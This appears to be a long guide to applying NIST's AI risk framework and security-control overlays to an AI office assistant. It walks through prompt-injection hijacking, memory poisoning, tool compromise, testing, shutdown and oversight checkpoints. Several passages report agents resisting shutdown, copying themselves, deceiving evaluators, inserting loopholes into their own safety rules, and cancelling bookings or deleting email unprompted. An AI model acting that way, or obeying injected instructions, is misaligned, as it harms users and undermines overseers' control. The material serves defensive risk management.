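An entry for MAP 1.1 might read: "Arranges meetings, handles routine mail and orders samples up to $400 for purchasing staff. Not for job applications, payroll or contract terms." The company can also judge a control incident against these exclusions. NIST's Playbook page *Map* also suggests looking for alternatives without AI. For instance, the supplier could pick a free half-hour on an ordinary booking page, without any email entering a model's context.

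NIST prefers systems with a narrow scope. It contrasts a chatbot that gives templated answers along a fixed path with open-ended chatbots, whose tasks and settings vary so much that their risks are hard to map. If mapping the risk is "prohibitively difficult", an organisation may consider not deploying the system. A strict reading of this advice could rule out most agents, since nobody can list every sequence of tool calls. A more workable approach is to map each tool and each dangerous combination of tools, and to record that the map is incomplete.

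Under MAP 3.5, the organisation has to assess its oversight process as well as define it. The company could plant a wrong bank account number in 20 of the assistant's drafts over three months and block any that the employee misses. If she catches 12, approval has failed in 40% of the tests, and the company should treat it as a partial control. NIST also advises organisations to retest their oversight process after extensive changes to it.

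For MAP 4.1, the Playbook suggests inventorying third-party hardware, software, models and data, and reviewing suppliers' release schedules for irregularities. The profile is less useful here because most of its ten suggestions for MAP 4.1 concern training data, intellectual property or privacy, and none covers a tool that an agent calls. The closest match is under GOVERN 4.2, where NIST wants organisations to include third-party plugins when they document a system's impacts.

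The estimates belong under MAP 5.1. The possible evidence NIST lists for them includes public incident reports and past uses in similar contexts. The company can therefore draw on EchoLeak for hijacking and the copied Postmark tool for tool compromise. It has much less evidence for failures that spread between agents, for which OWASP's shorter list gives no real example, so that estimate will be mostly guesswork.

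### Measure: tests and monitoring

MEASURE 2.4 and 2.7 both contain the phrase "as identified in the map function". A threat that the team missed under Map may therefore have no test or alert later, even if the company follows the framework carefully.

Attack tests belong under MEASURE 2.7, including repeated hijacking attempts like those in the CAISI tests. A test for memory poisoning needs at least two sessions, one in which the assistant reads the false statement and a later one in which it could act on that statement. For tool compromise, the team can change a tool's description in a test copy of the system and see whether the host asks for approval again. The Playbook's suggestions for this subcategory, which myctrl.tools reproduces, include tracking "time-to-bypass", or how long testers need to get past a safeguard. This gives some idea of how much effort an attack takes, which a success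 rate doesn't measure.

MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring the assistant's behaviour in production. Tests show what an attacker could make the assistant do, while monitoring can also catch harm that no tester thought of, such as a cancelled booking. The privacy risk of the monitoring logs belongs under MEASURE 2.10.

The profile contains no suggested actions for MEASURE 2.4 (production monitoring) or MAP 3.5 (human oversight), two of the outcomes that matter most for a system that acts by itself. NIST explains that its public working group concentrated on governance, content provenance (records of where text and images come from), testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. It says later versions may cover more subcategories. Some advice on monitoring appears elsewhere in the profile, for example under MANAGE 4.1.

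### Manage: treatment, shutdown and incidents

MANAGE 1.3 lists four ways to respond to a risk, and the company needs all four to handle the threats to its assistant. It can avoid a risk by denying the assistant access to payroll files, mitigate hijacking by restricting outgoing mail, and use a contract to transfer part of the cost of a hacked booking tool to the supplier. It can then accept the remaining risk. MANAGE 1.4 calls for documenting accepted risks to end users, so the employee should know how her assistant could still leak data.

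MANAGE 2.4 covers how to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system. For the assistant, that could mean having the employee take over a task, removing the mail tool, or cancelling every access token. NIST's *Manage*, another Playbook page, advises setting thresholds for these steps in advance, preserving evidence, and deciding the conditions a system must meet before it returns to use. It also recommends checking the effects on connected systems, which matters here because the purchasing agent has its own token and might complete a hostile order after the company has switched off the assistant.

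MANAGE 4.1 and 4.3 both apply after an alert. MANAGE 4.1 covers the plan for incident response, recovery and changes, and MANAGE 4.3 covers tracking incidents and informing the people affected. MANAGE 4.3 also includes errors, so it applies even if nobody attacked the assistant. In the profile, NIST also recommended recording near-misses, more than two years before the US agencies defined them for control incidents.

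### A risk-register entry for hijacking

A risk register lists an organisation's risks, with an estimate, a response and an owner for each. The entry below covers one form of agent hijacking, and all its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | 1, agent hijacking: a stranger's email makes the assistant send confidential files to an outside address |
| Assets | Contracts, price lists and supplier correspondence |
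| Hostile messages | 10 a month, or 120 a year (invented) |
| Success rate | 1% per message (invented) |
| Loss per success | $40,000 for investigation, legal work and lost business (invented) |
| Expected successes | 120 × 0.01 = 1.2 a year |
| Expected loss | 1.2 × $40,000 = $48,000 a year |
| Risk tolerance | $10,000 a year for any single threat (invented) |
| Response | Mitigate: the mail tool rejects every address outside the company and its approved suppliers |
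| Residual risk | $6,420 a year, accepted |
| Owner of the residual risk | Head of purchasing |
| Owner of the control | Head of IT security, who maintains the supplier list |
| Evidence | Hijacking tests every quarter; a weekly count of rejected messages |
| Next review | In six months, or after any change that reopens the assessment |

The new restriction doesn't stop the assistant from following hostile instructions, so the company still expects 1.2 hijackings a year. If an attacker can get data out in one of every ten hijackings, perhaps through an approved supplier's hacked mailbox or the text of a web search, the company can expect 0.12 leaks a year at $40,000 each. If each of the other 1.08 hijackings costs $1,500 to investigate, the residual risk is (0.12 × $40,000) + (1.08 × $1,500) = $4,800 + $1,620 = $6,420 a year.

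The restriction has a cost too. If the employee has to send ten emails a week to new contacts herself, at three minutes each, she spends 26 hours a year on them. At $60 an hour, that comes to $1,560, far less than the $41,580 reduction in expected loss.

The head of purchasing owns the residual risk because purchasing benefits from the assistant and can decide to stop using it. The security team can keep the supplier list accurate, but it shouldn't accept a business loss on another department's behalf. Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about such risks, so the owner needs to be senior enough to make this decision.

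### Why the figures are fragile

The company can count only the hostile messages it recognises. The success rate depends on the attacker's skill and may change with the next model. The cost of a leak is probably the least certain input. Hall and Atherton (2024) compiled resources for applying a draft of the profile, and they note that their collection lacks a method for estimating monetary losses from test results. In the profile, NIST describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature.

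Errors in the three inputs multiply. If each could be three times too high or too low, the expected loss, estimated at $48,000, could be anywhere from about $1,800 to $1.3 million. The precise-looking $6,420 also depends on the guess that one hijacking in ten still leaks data.

The company can correct such figures only slowly from experience. If the 1% rate is right and the year's 120 messages are independent, it has about a 30% chance of seeing no successful attack that year and a 34% chance of seeing two or more. A year with no recorded successes would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%, and it might also mean that nobody noticed a leak.

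The percentage reduction in expected loss is more reliable than the totals before and after the restriction. If the true number of hostile messages is three times higher, both totals triple, but the restriction still removes about 87% of the expected loss. That percentage depends only on how often attackers get around the restriction, which the company can test, and how much a contained hijacking costs compared with a leak. The register is therefore better for choosing between controls than for deciding how much money to set aside.

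NIST defines negative residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, but the assistant's threats overlap, so adding up the entries could count the same loss more than once. If a hostile email plants a false address in memory and the employee then approves a message to that address, the loss could appear under hijacking, memory poisoning and failed approval. The company should count the loss in one entry and refer to that entry from the others.

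### Where the framework gives little help

The framework fits the assistant well in several places. It covers harm without an attacker, treats human oversight as something to assess, and includes suppliers. In the profile, NIST also warns that models can infer sensitive information by combining scattered sources, as in the salary example from Anthropic's filing. The framework fits four features of agents less well.

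*Authority that passes between agents.* GOVERN 2.1 concerns the roles of individuals and teams, and the Playbook prompts organisations to document the "delegation of authorities of personnel". There is no equivalent for an assistant that gives a purchasing agent permission to spend $400. The company could list the purchasing agent as a component under MAP 4.1 without recording what authority it receives, whether it can pass that authority on, or who can withdraw it. The inventory should include all three.

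*Tools that change after review.* MANAGE 3.1 calls for regular monitoring of third-party resources, and NIST recommends reviewing suppliers' change plans. But the booking firm can change its hosted tool without announcing it. With a review every six months, a harmful change would go unexamined for three months on average, unless the host's comparison of descriptions and addresses caught it.

Some actions can't be undone, so switching off a system limits harm only if most of the harm is still to come. If the company takes 15 minutes to notice a hijacked assistant that sends one email a minute, 15 emails have already left. The Core mentions recovery and systems that "fail safely", but it doesn't separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. The company can make that distinction for each tool, for example by letting the assistant edit the calendar freely if the old version remains available,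 but requiring approval before a payment. A ten-minute delay on outgoing mail would make some mistakes reversible.

*When a new tool reopens the assessment.* NIST expects organisations to keep applying Map as "context, capabilities, risks, benefits, and potential impacts evolve over time". This clearly covers a new tool, but it doesn't specify which changes are large enough to matter. The profile's list of events that call for a new assessment includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), adding retrieval-augmented generation, and using a model in a new domain or for an untested purpose, but not adding a tool.

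### When to reopen the assessment

Suppose the employee adds a translation tool, run by an outside company, so that the assistant can read letters from foreign suppliers. The model, its fine-tuning and the assistant's purpose stay the same. But the tool sends text outside the company, which gives an attacker another way to extract data. If half of hijackings now lead to a leak instead of one in ten, the expected yearly loss becomes 0.6 × $40,000 + 0.6 × $1,500, or $24,900. This is almost four times the accepted residual risk and well above the company's tolerance.

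A full reassessment for every new tool would take too much time, and staff would probably start adding tools without telling anyone. Three questions can identify the tools that need one:

- Does the tool bring in text that outsiders can write?
- Does it give the assistant access to data it couldn't reach before?
- Can it send data out, or make a change that nobody can undo?

A currency converter that runs on the company's own computer and uses a fixed table of rates would get three noes. The company would still have to check its description for tool shadowing and add it to the inventory. One yes should be enough to reopen the relevant entries. Other changes can also make an earlier assessment unreliable:

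| Change | Why the old assessment may fail | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New tool with at least one yes, or a wider permission | It may add hostile text, sensitive data or a way out | MAP 4.1 and 5.1, MEASURE 2.7 |
| New owner, description or address for a tool | The company reviewed something different | GOVERN 6.1, MAP 4.1 |
| New version of the model or harness | Earlier test results describe the old version | MEASURE 2.7 |
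| Another agent that gives or receives instructions | Errors and authority can travel further | GOVERN 2.1, MAP 3.5 and 4.1 |
| New group of users or kind of task | Expectations and possible losses differ | MAP 1.1, 3.5 and 5.1 |
| Incident, near-miss or stronger published attack | The likelihood estimate is out of date | MAP 5.1, MEASURE 2.7, MANAGE 1.3 |

The harness can detect some of these changes. It could refuse to load a tool that has no current inventory entry, which would stop the employee from using the translation tool until someone had answered the three questions. Changes to a hosted model are harder to catch because its developer can make them without any action by the company, so the contract should require notice of new versions.

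### Whether the framework is too general

Very different efforts can satisfy the same subcategory, as the earlier example of two firms' security evaluations showed. MANAGE 2.4 has the same weakness, since "IT can switch the assistant off" fits its wording just as well as a plan that names the person on duty, the threshold and the tokens to cancel does. The privacy organisation EPIC seems to have noticed a milder version of this problem. Its *Framing the Risk Management Framework* was written to turn NIST's recommendations into "more actionable instructions".

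Defenders reply that the generality is deliberate. NIST describes the Playbook as "not a one-size-fits-all resource" and doesn't expect users to adopt every suggestion. A rule requiring approval before an agent sends mail would suit the office assistant but be useless for an agent that controls a warehouse. A trade article in Reworked concedes that the framework "doesn't solve the problem for you". On this view, the framework is valuable because it brings the right people together to answer questions at the right time and gives them a structure for recording the answers.

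The two NIST texts offer some support for this defence, because they illustrate how quickly detailed advice can go out of date when the technology changes. The Core is older and more general than the profile, yet it often fits the office assistant better. Its phrase "monitored when in production" applies to an agent as naturally as to a chatbot. Three of the profile's nine suggestions for MEASURE 2.7 concern content provenance or how authentic people find AI-generated content. These were prominent worries in 2024 but have little to do with an assistant that books rooms.

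But the defence doesn't justify the four gaps. Agents in hospitals, banks and warehouses may all pass authority to other agents, rely on tools that change, and take irreversible actions. Guidance on these points would be useful in every sector, and NIST could put it in a profile without making the Core less general.

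## Proposed agent profiles for the NIST AI RMF

NIST has no profile for agents, but anyone can add detail to the framework's public subcategories. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, did so in its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), from a news site about online advertising, dates the release to 15 February 2026, lists six authors, led by Nada Madkour and Jessica Newman, and gives the length as 67 pages. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a critique published three weeks later, gives 55 pages, so there may be two versions. The critique still calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing agents' risks.

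Madkour and colleagues argue that most existing frameworks concentrate on the model and can miss risks from tools, surroundings and communication between agents. The company could still lose a contract through the mail tool even if the office assistant's model passed all its developer's tests. The profile covers single agents and groups of agents, with models that are open or closed, general or specialised. It also sets out who should do what, such as vendors disclosing the risks of their agents' workflows and buyers putting agent-specific safeguards in their contracts.

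### What the Berkeley profile adds to a threat model

Under Map, the profile sorts risks into seven categories, including privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, human-computer interaction and loss of control. A team could use these categories as prompts alongside STRIDE or OWASP's questions. Madkour and colleagues also warn that an agent's risk is more than the sum of its functions, because combined abilities can create new threats. A team that assessed file access and outgoing mail separately would miss the most obvious way the office assistant could leak data, which is by reading a private file and emailing its contents to an outsider.

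For security tests, they recommend starting with the deterministic protections outside the model and then testing how well the model resists prompt injection.

The profile covers harm by an agent that nobody has compromised. According to PPC Land, the profile's longest guidance concerns loss of control, which includes agents acting faster than anyone can monitor them, resisting shutdown, copying themselves or deceiving their evaluators. In one scenario, an agent helps draft its own safety rules and slips in a loophole. Madkour and colleagues would treat sufficiently capable agents as untrusted without assuming that they mean harm.

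More ordinary failures also appear, such as a false output that other agents reuse or an accident that nobody notices because people supervise less. These matter more for an office assistant, but a small company would have to pick them out from advice on biological weapons and self-copying agents, most of which it doesn't need.

The profile addresses the four gaps in NIST's framework to different degrees:

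| Gap for agents | What the Berkeley profile recommends | Possible change for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that passes between agents | Policies on delegated decisions; secure ways to delegate | Record the purchasing agent's $400 limit and who can withdraw it |
| Tools that change after review | Agent-specific safeguards in contracts | Require notice before the booking firm changes its tool |
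| Actions that nobody can undo | Real-time failure detection for high-stakes, irreversible actions | Check payments and outside email as they happen |
| New tools that reopen the assessment | Assessment of combined capabilities | Test the translation tool together with file access |

The last two columns match least closely in the second row, because a contract requires notice only if the company thinks to ask for it.

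### Checkpoints, shutdown and joint tests

Stanford Law School focuses on the profile's guidance for human oversight (MAP 3.5) and for retiring and deactivating systems (GOVERN 1.7 and MANAGE 2.4). The guidance on human oversight fills a gap in NIST's Generative AI Profile.

Madkour and colleagues recommend checkpoints where an agent must stop for human review. The agent can stop when it reaches a numerical limit, such as a maximum time without supervision or number of calls to other systems, or when a particular event occurs, such as a request outside its agreed scope. The office assistant might stop after 30 tool calls, or as soon as it tries to open a payroll file. Software would monitor routine actions, people would review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee would handle the most critical issues.

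Stanford Law School objects that an agent may search, fetch data and delegate work within a single run, so a person at a checkpoint can only review what has already happened. This is a fair criticism of the numerical limits. If the assistant sends a contract to a stranger in its fourth tool call, a stop after the thirtieth comes too late. The critique also claims that such agents don't act in discrete steps, but the office assistant does. Its harness runs one tool call at a time and can pause before any of them. The critique's alternative, human approval before specified risky actions, depends on being able to pause in this way. Madkour and colleagues also want a person to approve anything an agent communicates externally, so some of their oversight happens before the agent acts.

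For lower-stakes work, they allow "guardian agents" to supervise other agents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, is more sceptical of this because agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots.

The profile's shutdown guidance starts with automatic triggers, such as an agent reaching data outside its authorised scope. The severity of the event determines whether the shutdown is partial or complete. In a partial shutdown, for instance, the company could remove the assistant's access to mail but keep its access to the calendar. A manual switch remains as a last resort. Madkour and colleagues also call for safeguards against agents that try to circumvent a shutdown, and for an investigation of the cause before anyone reactivates the agent.

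According to a Stanford Law School critique, the proposed profiles don't explain how a shutdown mechanism would survive an agent that works around it, and stopping one agent doesn't stop others to which it has already passed work. Its author promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls, which includes rollback, quarantine, protected communication between agents, and spending caps. For the office assistant, the identity system can provide much of this protection. If the company cancels both agents' tokens, services that check for cancellation will refuse their requests, regardless of what either model does.

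Under Measure, Madkour and colleagues recommend comparing a group of agents with individual agents that do separate parts of the same task. Suppose the assistant passes on the wrong quantity in 2% of test orders, and the purchasing agent gets 1% wrong when its instructions are correct. If these errors are independent, about 3% of complete orders should fail (1 − 0.98 × 0.99). At that rate, 100 orders would produce nine or more failures less than 1% of the time, so if nine fail, the handover is probably causing additional errors that tests of either agent alone would miss.

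Madkour and colleagues also want tests under partial system failures, tight deadlines and sudden changes. A deadline test could show whether the assistant cancels a colleague's booking when every room is taken. They acknowledge that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose AI and that many measurement methods are still immature.

### Degrees of autonomy

The Berkeley profile also scales governance with an agent's autonomy. It defines six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. For L4 and L5, the profile calls for emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions.

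Scales like this are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates agents that companies build for themselves, mentions a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely and the car industry's levels of driving automation. For agents, it adopts a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, based on the user's role. At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent consults them only in specified risky situations. The office assistant would fit level 4 because it asks the employee about payments and outside email but not about calendar entries. If Berkeley's L4 means roughly the same, the assistant would need all three of the stronger controls.

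That classification assumes that employees read requests before approving them. An employee who clicks "allow" without reading is closer to an observer, so the assistant may be running at level 5 while the company's records show level 4. Planting errors, such as the wrong bank account numbers suggested earlier for testing approval, would help the company detect this.

Autonomy is also a poor measure of possible harm. A car can injure people at any level of driving automation, but two agents at the same level may have completely different tools. An agent that files newsletters without asking could reach L5, while one that asks before sending large payments to any account would rank lower. If controls depended only on level, the newsletter agent would need the stricter ones. The Berkeley profile partly compensates with extra monitoring for irreversible actions.

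*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from the autonomy an organisation is willing to take responsibility for. Its five allowed levels run from A1, where the agent performs a bounded task only when a person calls it, to A5, where it has delegated authority across an organisation. At A3, an agent carries out multi-step tasks while people can still interrupt and reverse its actions. Most of the office assistant's work fits A3, but outside email doesn't because nobody can reverse it. Since a single level for the whole assistant would hide this difference, the company could allow A3 for the calendar and keep outside email at a lower level.

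*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) instead proposes a score with four dimensions, each rated from 1 to 3: autonomy (A), reversibility (R), "blast radius", or how far damage can spread (B), and how quickly the system's decision policy changes (M). Higher ratings appear to mean more risk, so a 3 for reversibility would mean that an action is hard to undo. The score is

ARS = w<sub>A</sub>A + w<sub>R</sub>R + w<sub>B</sub>B + w<sub>M</sub>M

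where each institution chooses weights that add up to one. A score of 2.5 or more would provisionally make additional controls mandatory. The table applies equal weights to three of the proposal's examples and to invented ratings for the office assistant.

| System | A | R | B | M | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading rules engine | 1–2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5–1.75 |
| Trading agent that keeps updating its policy | 3 | 2–3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5–2.75 |
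| Multi-module content pipeline | 2–3 | 3 | 1–2 | 2 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Office assistant (invented ratings) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |

Averaging the ratings can hide a serious danger. With equal weights, the four ratings must total at least 10 out of 12 to reach the threshold, so an agent with a fixed policy (M = 1) needs a 3 in every other dimension. If such an agent paid invoices, with irreversible actions and company-wide reach, it would fall short at 2.25 if its autonomy were 2. Different weights could change this, but it would be simpler to require strong controls for any action that is both irreversible and costly, whatever the agent's overall score.

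### The Cloud Security Alliance draft and evidence of use

The Cloud Security Alliance's research lab released its own draft agent profile in March 2026. Like Berkeley's, it extends the AI RMF instead of replacing it. It carries much less weight, though, because the lab describes its papers as unofficial and AI-assisted, while six named researchers stand behind the Berkeley profile. The draft says NIST plans to release an "Interoperability Profile" in late 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February, promises research and guidelines on agents but doesn't mention such a profile, so companies can't count on it.

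The draft has nevertheless found a use in auditing. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI audits, lists the draft among the strongest framework sources for its category on agents. That category covers tool use, unintended consequences and failures that spread between agents. One of its examples is an agent that has permission to delete things and interprets an instruction too broadly, similar to the email deletion in Anthropic's filing.

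An auditor who followed this classification could use the draft when examining the assistant's tool calls and its orders to the purchasing agent. Applying the Berkeley profile would change these same areas, as well as how the company keeps its logs. Madkour and colleagues recognise that comprehensive logging can amount to continuous surveillance. They recommend recording only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting it, and setting a maximum retention period. This is hard to reconcile with saving the assistant's full context for incident investigations. Keeping full contexts for a short period and tool calls for longer might be a workable compromise.

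There is little public evidence that companies have adopted either profile. Gekker and colleagues cite Berkeley's as an example of assessing both an agent's outcomes and how it reaches them. But in July 2026, five months after that profile's release, they still recommended building a prototype risk management framework for agents. The experts they consulted ranked such a framework tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells agent oversight tools and could gain from this recommendation.

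NIST's next profile, for critical infrastructure, may cover agents to some extent. Its *Concept Note* aims to give operators "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools". The profile would help a power company more directly than an office that orders packaging.

### Whether agents need a separate profile

Agent profiles have wide support. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed the more than 80 substantive comments that NIST received on agent security. The most common position, which Amazon and Microsoft share, is that NIST should add agent-specific profiles or control overlays to its existing frameworks rather than build a separate regime. A company could then keep its current inventory, roles and risk register, and add only what agents require. A detailed profile would also make evaluations easier to compare.

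Detailed guidance goes out of date quickly, though. The Berkeley profile cites the shutdown test on OpenAI's o3, which is no longer a current model. It also came out eight months before the US agencies defined control incidents. A company relying on the profile alone would already need to supplement it.

Precise rules can also encourage companies to follow the wording without serving its purpose. If a checkpoint comes after 30 tool calls, a developer can combine ten actions into one call and reduce the number of checkpoints without making the agent any safer. The pressure to do this could grow even if the profile stays voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use published NIST standards as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to adopt them. An insurer can check that a company has a checkpoint much more easily than it can check whether anyone there reviews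 the agent's actions carefully.

ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST against guidance that assumes every firm has the resources of the largest technology companies. A three-person firm can't convene a senior committee to oversee its AI office assistant, but it can require approval for payments and name someone to switch the assistant off.

NIST could reduce these problems by separating lasting outcomes from details that change. The profile could require companies to record delegated authority, distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and test agents together. A shorter annex, which NIST could revise more often, could list current attacks, test methods and suggested thresholds. Gekker and colleagues propose formal reviews when an agent gains a significant new ability, such as access to an outside service or the power to create other agents. This rule would have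 covered the office assistant's translation tool even if NIST had not foreseen it.

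## Security controls for agents: NIST's overlay project

Even a detailed profile mostly describes results an organisation should achieve. Whoever configures the office assistant's mail tool needs more specific instructions, such as which addresses to block and who may change the list. Many security teams take such instructions from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. This gives them a second way to manage agent threats, besides the AI RMF. They match each threat to a control, and an assessor later checks that the control works.

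### The catalogue and its overlays

SP 800-53 contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a control), in 20 families. AC-6, for example, is the sixth control in the Access Control family, and SI is the abbreviation for the System and Information Integrity family. Some controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to repeat a check. A companion document, SP 800-53B, defines three starting sets, called baselines, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. US federal agencies have to start from one of these, and private companies can use them voluntarily.

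A *control overlay* adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay's writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in details the catalogue leaves blank. For example, the vulnerability scanning control (RA-5) leaves open when to scan. In its draft wording for one type of AI, NIST recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. An overlay for agents could add a scan after the agent gets any new tool, which the Generative AI Profile does not list as a reason for a new assessment.

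NIST doesn't require organisations to use its overlays. It expects them to borrow whichever suggestions they need from the overlays and the AI RMF Playbook, which are useful for different things. MANAGE 1.3 calls for a response to each high-priority risk, and the risk register's response to hijacking was a mail tool that rejects unapproved addresses. In SP 800-53, this is a form of information flow enforcement (AC-4), so even an assessor who has never examined an AI agent would know roughly how to check it.

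### The missing agent overlay

NIST began the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project with a concept paper on 14 August 2025. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed it SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The five proposed use cases are generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI development. Predictive AI uses past data to forecast or classify, for example to estimate which machine will break down next.

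The office assistant is a single agent when it arranges a meeting, but it becomes part of a multi-agent system when it sends an order to the purchasing agent. A company that applied only the single-agent controls could overlook that handover.

The timetable has slipped repeatedly. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it planned the first drafts for April to June and made agents the subject of the last of five reports, IR 8605D. In May, NIST's Victoria Pillitteri expected a draft of the predictive overlay that summer, a draft of the agent overlay in late summer or early autumn, and final versions by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). On 2 December 2026, NIST's project page still had only an outline of the predictive overlay and nothing for agents.

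NIST (2026) had issued that outline for a workshop in January. It describes a method that NIST would presumably use for agents too:

1. Match the attacks in NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify the controls that the organisation should already have, on the assumption that it has implemented the moderate baseline.
3. Tailor the controls to the use case.

The November draft of the taxonomy includes an index of attacks on agents, so an agent overlay should have plenty of entries to match for hijacking. But a first step that starts from a list of attacks would miss harm an agent causes without being attacked, such as when an assistant cancels a colleague's booking on its own initiative. Anthropic found the same gap in NIST's other security documents. NIST invited proposals for controls that SP 800-53 lacks, and the October guidance on control incidents would be a good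 source of them.

The baseline assumption is also a problem for small firms. The moderate baseline has nearly 300 controls and enhancements. A government contractor may have implemented them all, but a ten-person company using an agent as an office assistant probably hasn't. If it followed only the overlay, it could set careful limits for its agent and still lack a reliable backup. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and intends to revisit it.

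The outline also includes a separate control, SA-11(2), for threat modelling and vulnerability analysis by developers. The moderate baseline doesn't include this control, so an organisation could meet the baseline without a threat model for its AI system. The overlay would add the control and have developers update their understanding of the threats from development to deployment.

### Three controls on the office assistant

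*Least privilege (AC-6)* carries over well to agents. The control applies to programs acting for users as well as to users themselves, so it already covers the office assistant. NIST's outline explicitly names AI agents among the "non-human identities" that the control covers. The outline also suggests giving automated components their own identities instead of shared accounts.

The main adjustment is to how often permissions change. NIST expects them to change over an AI model's life cycle, but the permissions the assistant needs can change within minutes. It needs access to the calendar and the supplier's messages to arrange a meeting. If it then orders sample boxes, it also needs authority to spend up to $400, which it should lose once the order is complete. An overlay could recommend permissions that expire when the task ends.

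Least privilege doesn't address dangerous combinations of permissions, though. The renewal task requires access to both the contract and outgoing mail, so least privilege allows both.

*Information flow enforcement (AC-4)* addresses this by controlling where information may go as well as who may read it. A company might allow contract terms to go only to the firm that signed the contract. In an ordinary mail system, a gateway could enforce this rule by looking for a "confidential" label on attachments. But the assistant can read the contract and write a new sentence, such as "we would accept a 6% price rise". The sentence has no label and may not match any passage in the contract, so the gateway lets it through.

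AC-4 therefore needs new wording for agents. Anything the model writes should inherit the strictest confidentiality label in its context, just as it inherits the trust level of the least trusted text. This rule can also restrict tasks that don't involve confidential files. Suppose the assistant handles 15 tasks a day, six of them involve a confidential file, and the first of these is the third task. If all the tasks share one context, 13 of them are restricted, compared with six if each task has a fresh context. A design like CaMeL, which tracks individual values, could restrict even less.

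AC-4 isn't among the 11 controls that NIST worked out in the outline or the 48 others it proposed, although NIST says the list is incomplete. The omission matters more for a system that writes emails than for one that predicts machine failures. The outline includes a control against data theft, SC-7(10), but its guidance concentrates on theft of the model and its training data, while the company with the office assistant is more worried about theft of its contracts.

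*Input validation (SI-10)* checks whether an input has an acceptable form and content. A date field can reject "31 February", and a quantity field can reject a negative number. The control fails for email, where the assistant needs it most, because an email can contain almost any sentence. "Please send the contract to our new address" has a normal length and ordinary characters and may well be a genuine request, so no format rule can determine whether the assistant should obey it.

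For a related control, SI-3(8), NIST's outline recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as systems detect SQL injection. That may work for a predictive system with a fixed input format, but one of the outline's two use cases is a program that screens job applicants' CVs. A month earlier, the UK's NCSC had used a CV with a hidden instruction to show why prompt injection differs from SQL injection. If a language model does the screening, the comparison to SQL injection is falsely reassuring.

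Validation still works on the model's output. A tool call has named fields, so the harness can check the amount, the date and the recipient before anything happens. The difference becomes clear when an assessor tests the controls on a copy of the assistant:

| Control | Test | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | Request a payroll file during a meeting task | If the file server refuses, the limit holds whatever the model wants |
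| AC-4 | Have the assistant summarise a contract and email the summary to an outsider | If the harness stops a reworded summary, it isn't relying on matching text |
| SI-10 on incoming mail | Send 200 hostile emails with different wording | Even if all 200 fail, the next one might succeed |
| SI-10 on tool calls | Submit an order for $401 and another to an unlisted supplier | If the harness rejects both, the assessor can inspect the rule and expect the same result next time |

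### The Cyber AI Profile

Many companies organise their security around a different NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). Like the AI RMF, it lists outcomes under a few broad functions, but it covers cybersecurity in general. IR 8596, the Cyber AI Profile, applies those outcomes to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. The office assistant falls mainly under the first.

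The profile and the overlays are meant to fit together. For example, one CSF outcome is that an organisation manages access permissions according to least privilege. The profile would explain what this means for AI, the overlay would adapt AC-6, and the company would then set the assistant's permissions. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* says the overlay project grew out of feedback at a workshop on the profile. NIST wanted to develop the outcomes and the practical guidance together so that each could inform the other.

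*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is still an initial preliminary draft, released on 16 December 2025. It received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). Pillitteri expected the profile in summer 2026, but in mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The next step is an initial public draft, so a final version is probably not imminent.

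### What NIST heard about agents

NIST's request for information on agent security was open from 8 January to 9 March 2026. Its questions included whether some existing cybersecurity practices might be inappropriate for agents and how well organisations could undo an agent's unwanted actions. In May, NIST published a summary of the answers as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The summary reports wide agreement among commenters that agents present new threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

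The independent review by Wallsten and Oh Lam describes the individual filings in more detail. Amazon called the constraints around an agent a "security box" and said they make agents usable. Okta, which sells identity software, wanted companies to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". Both ideas fit fairly easily into the existing catalogue.

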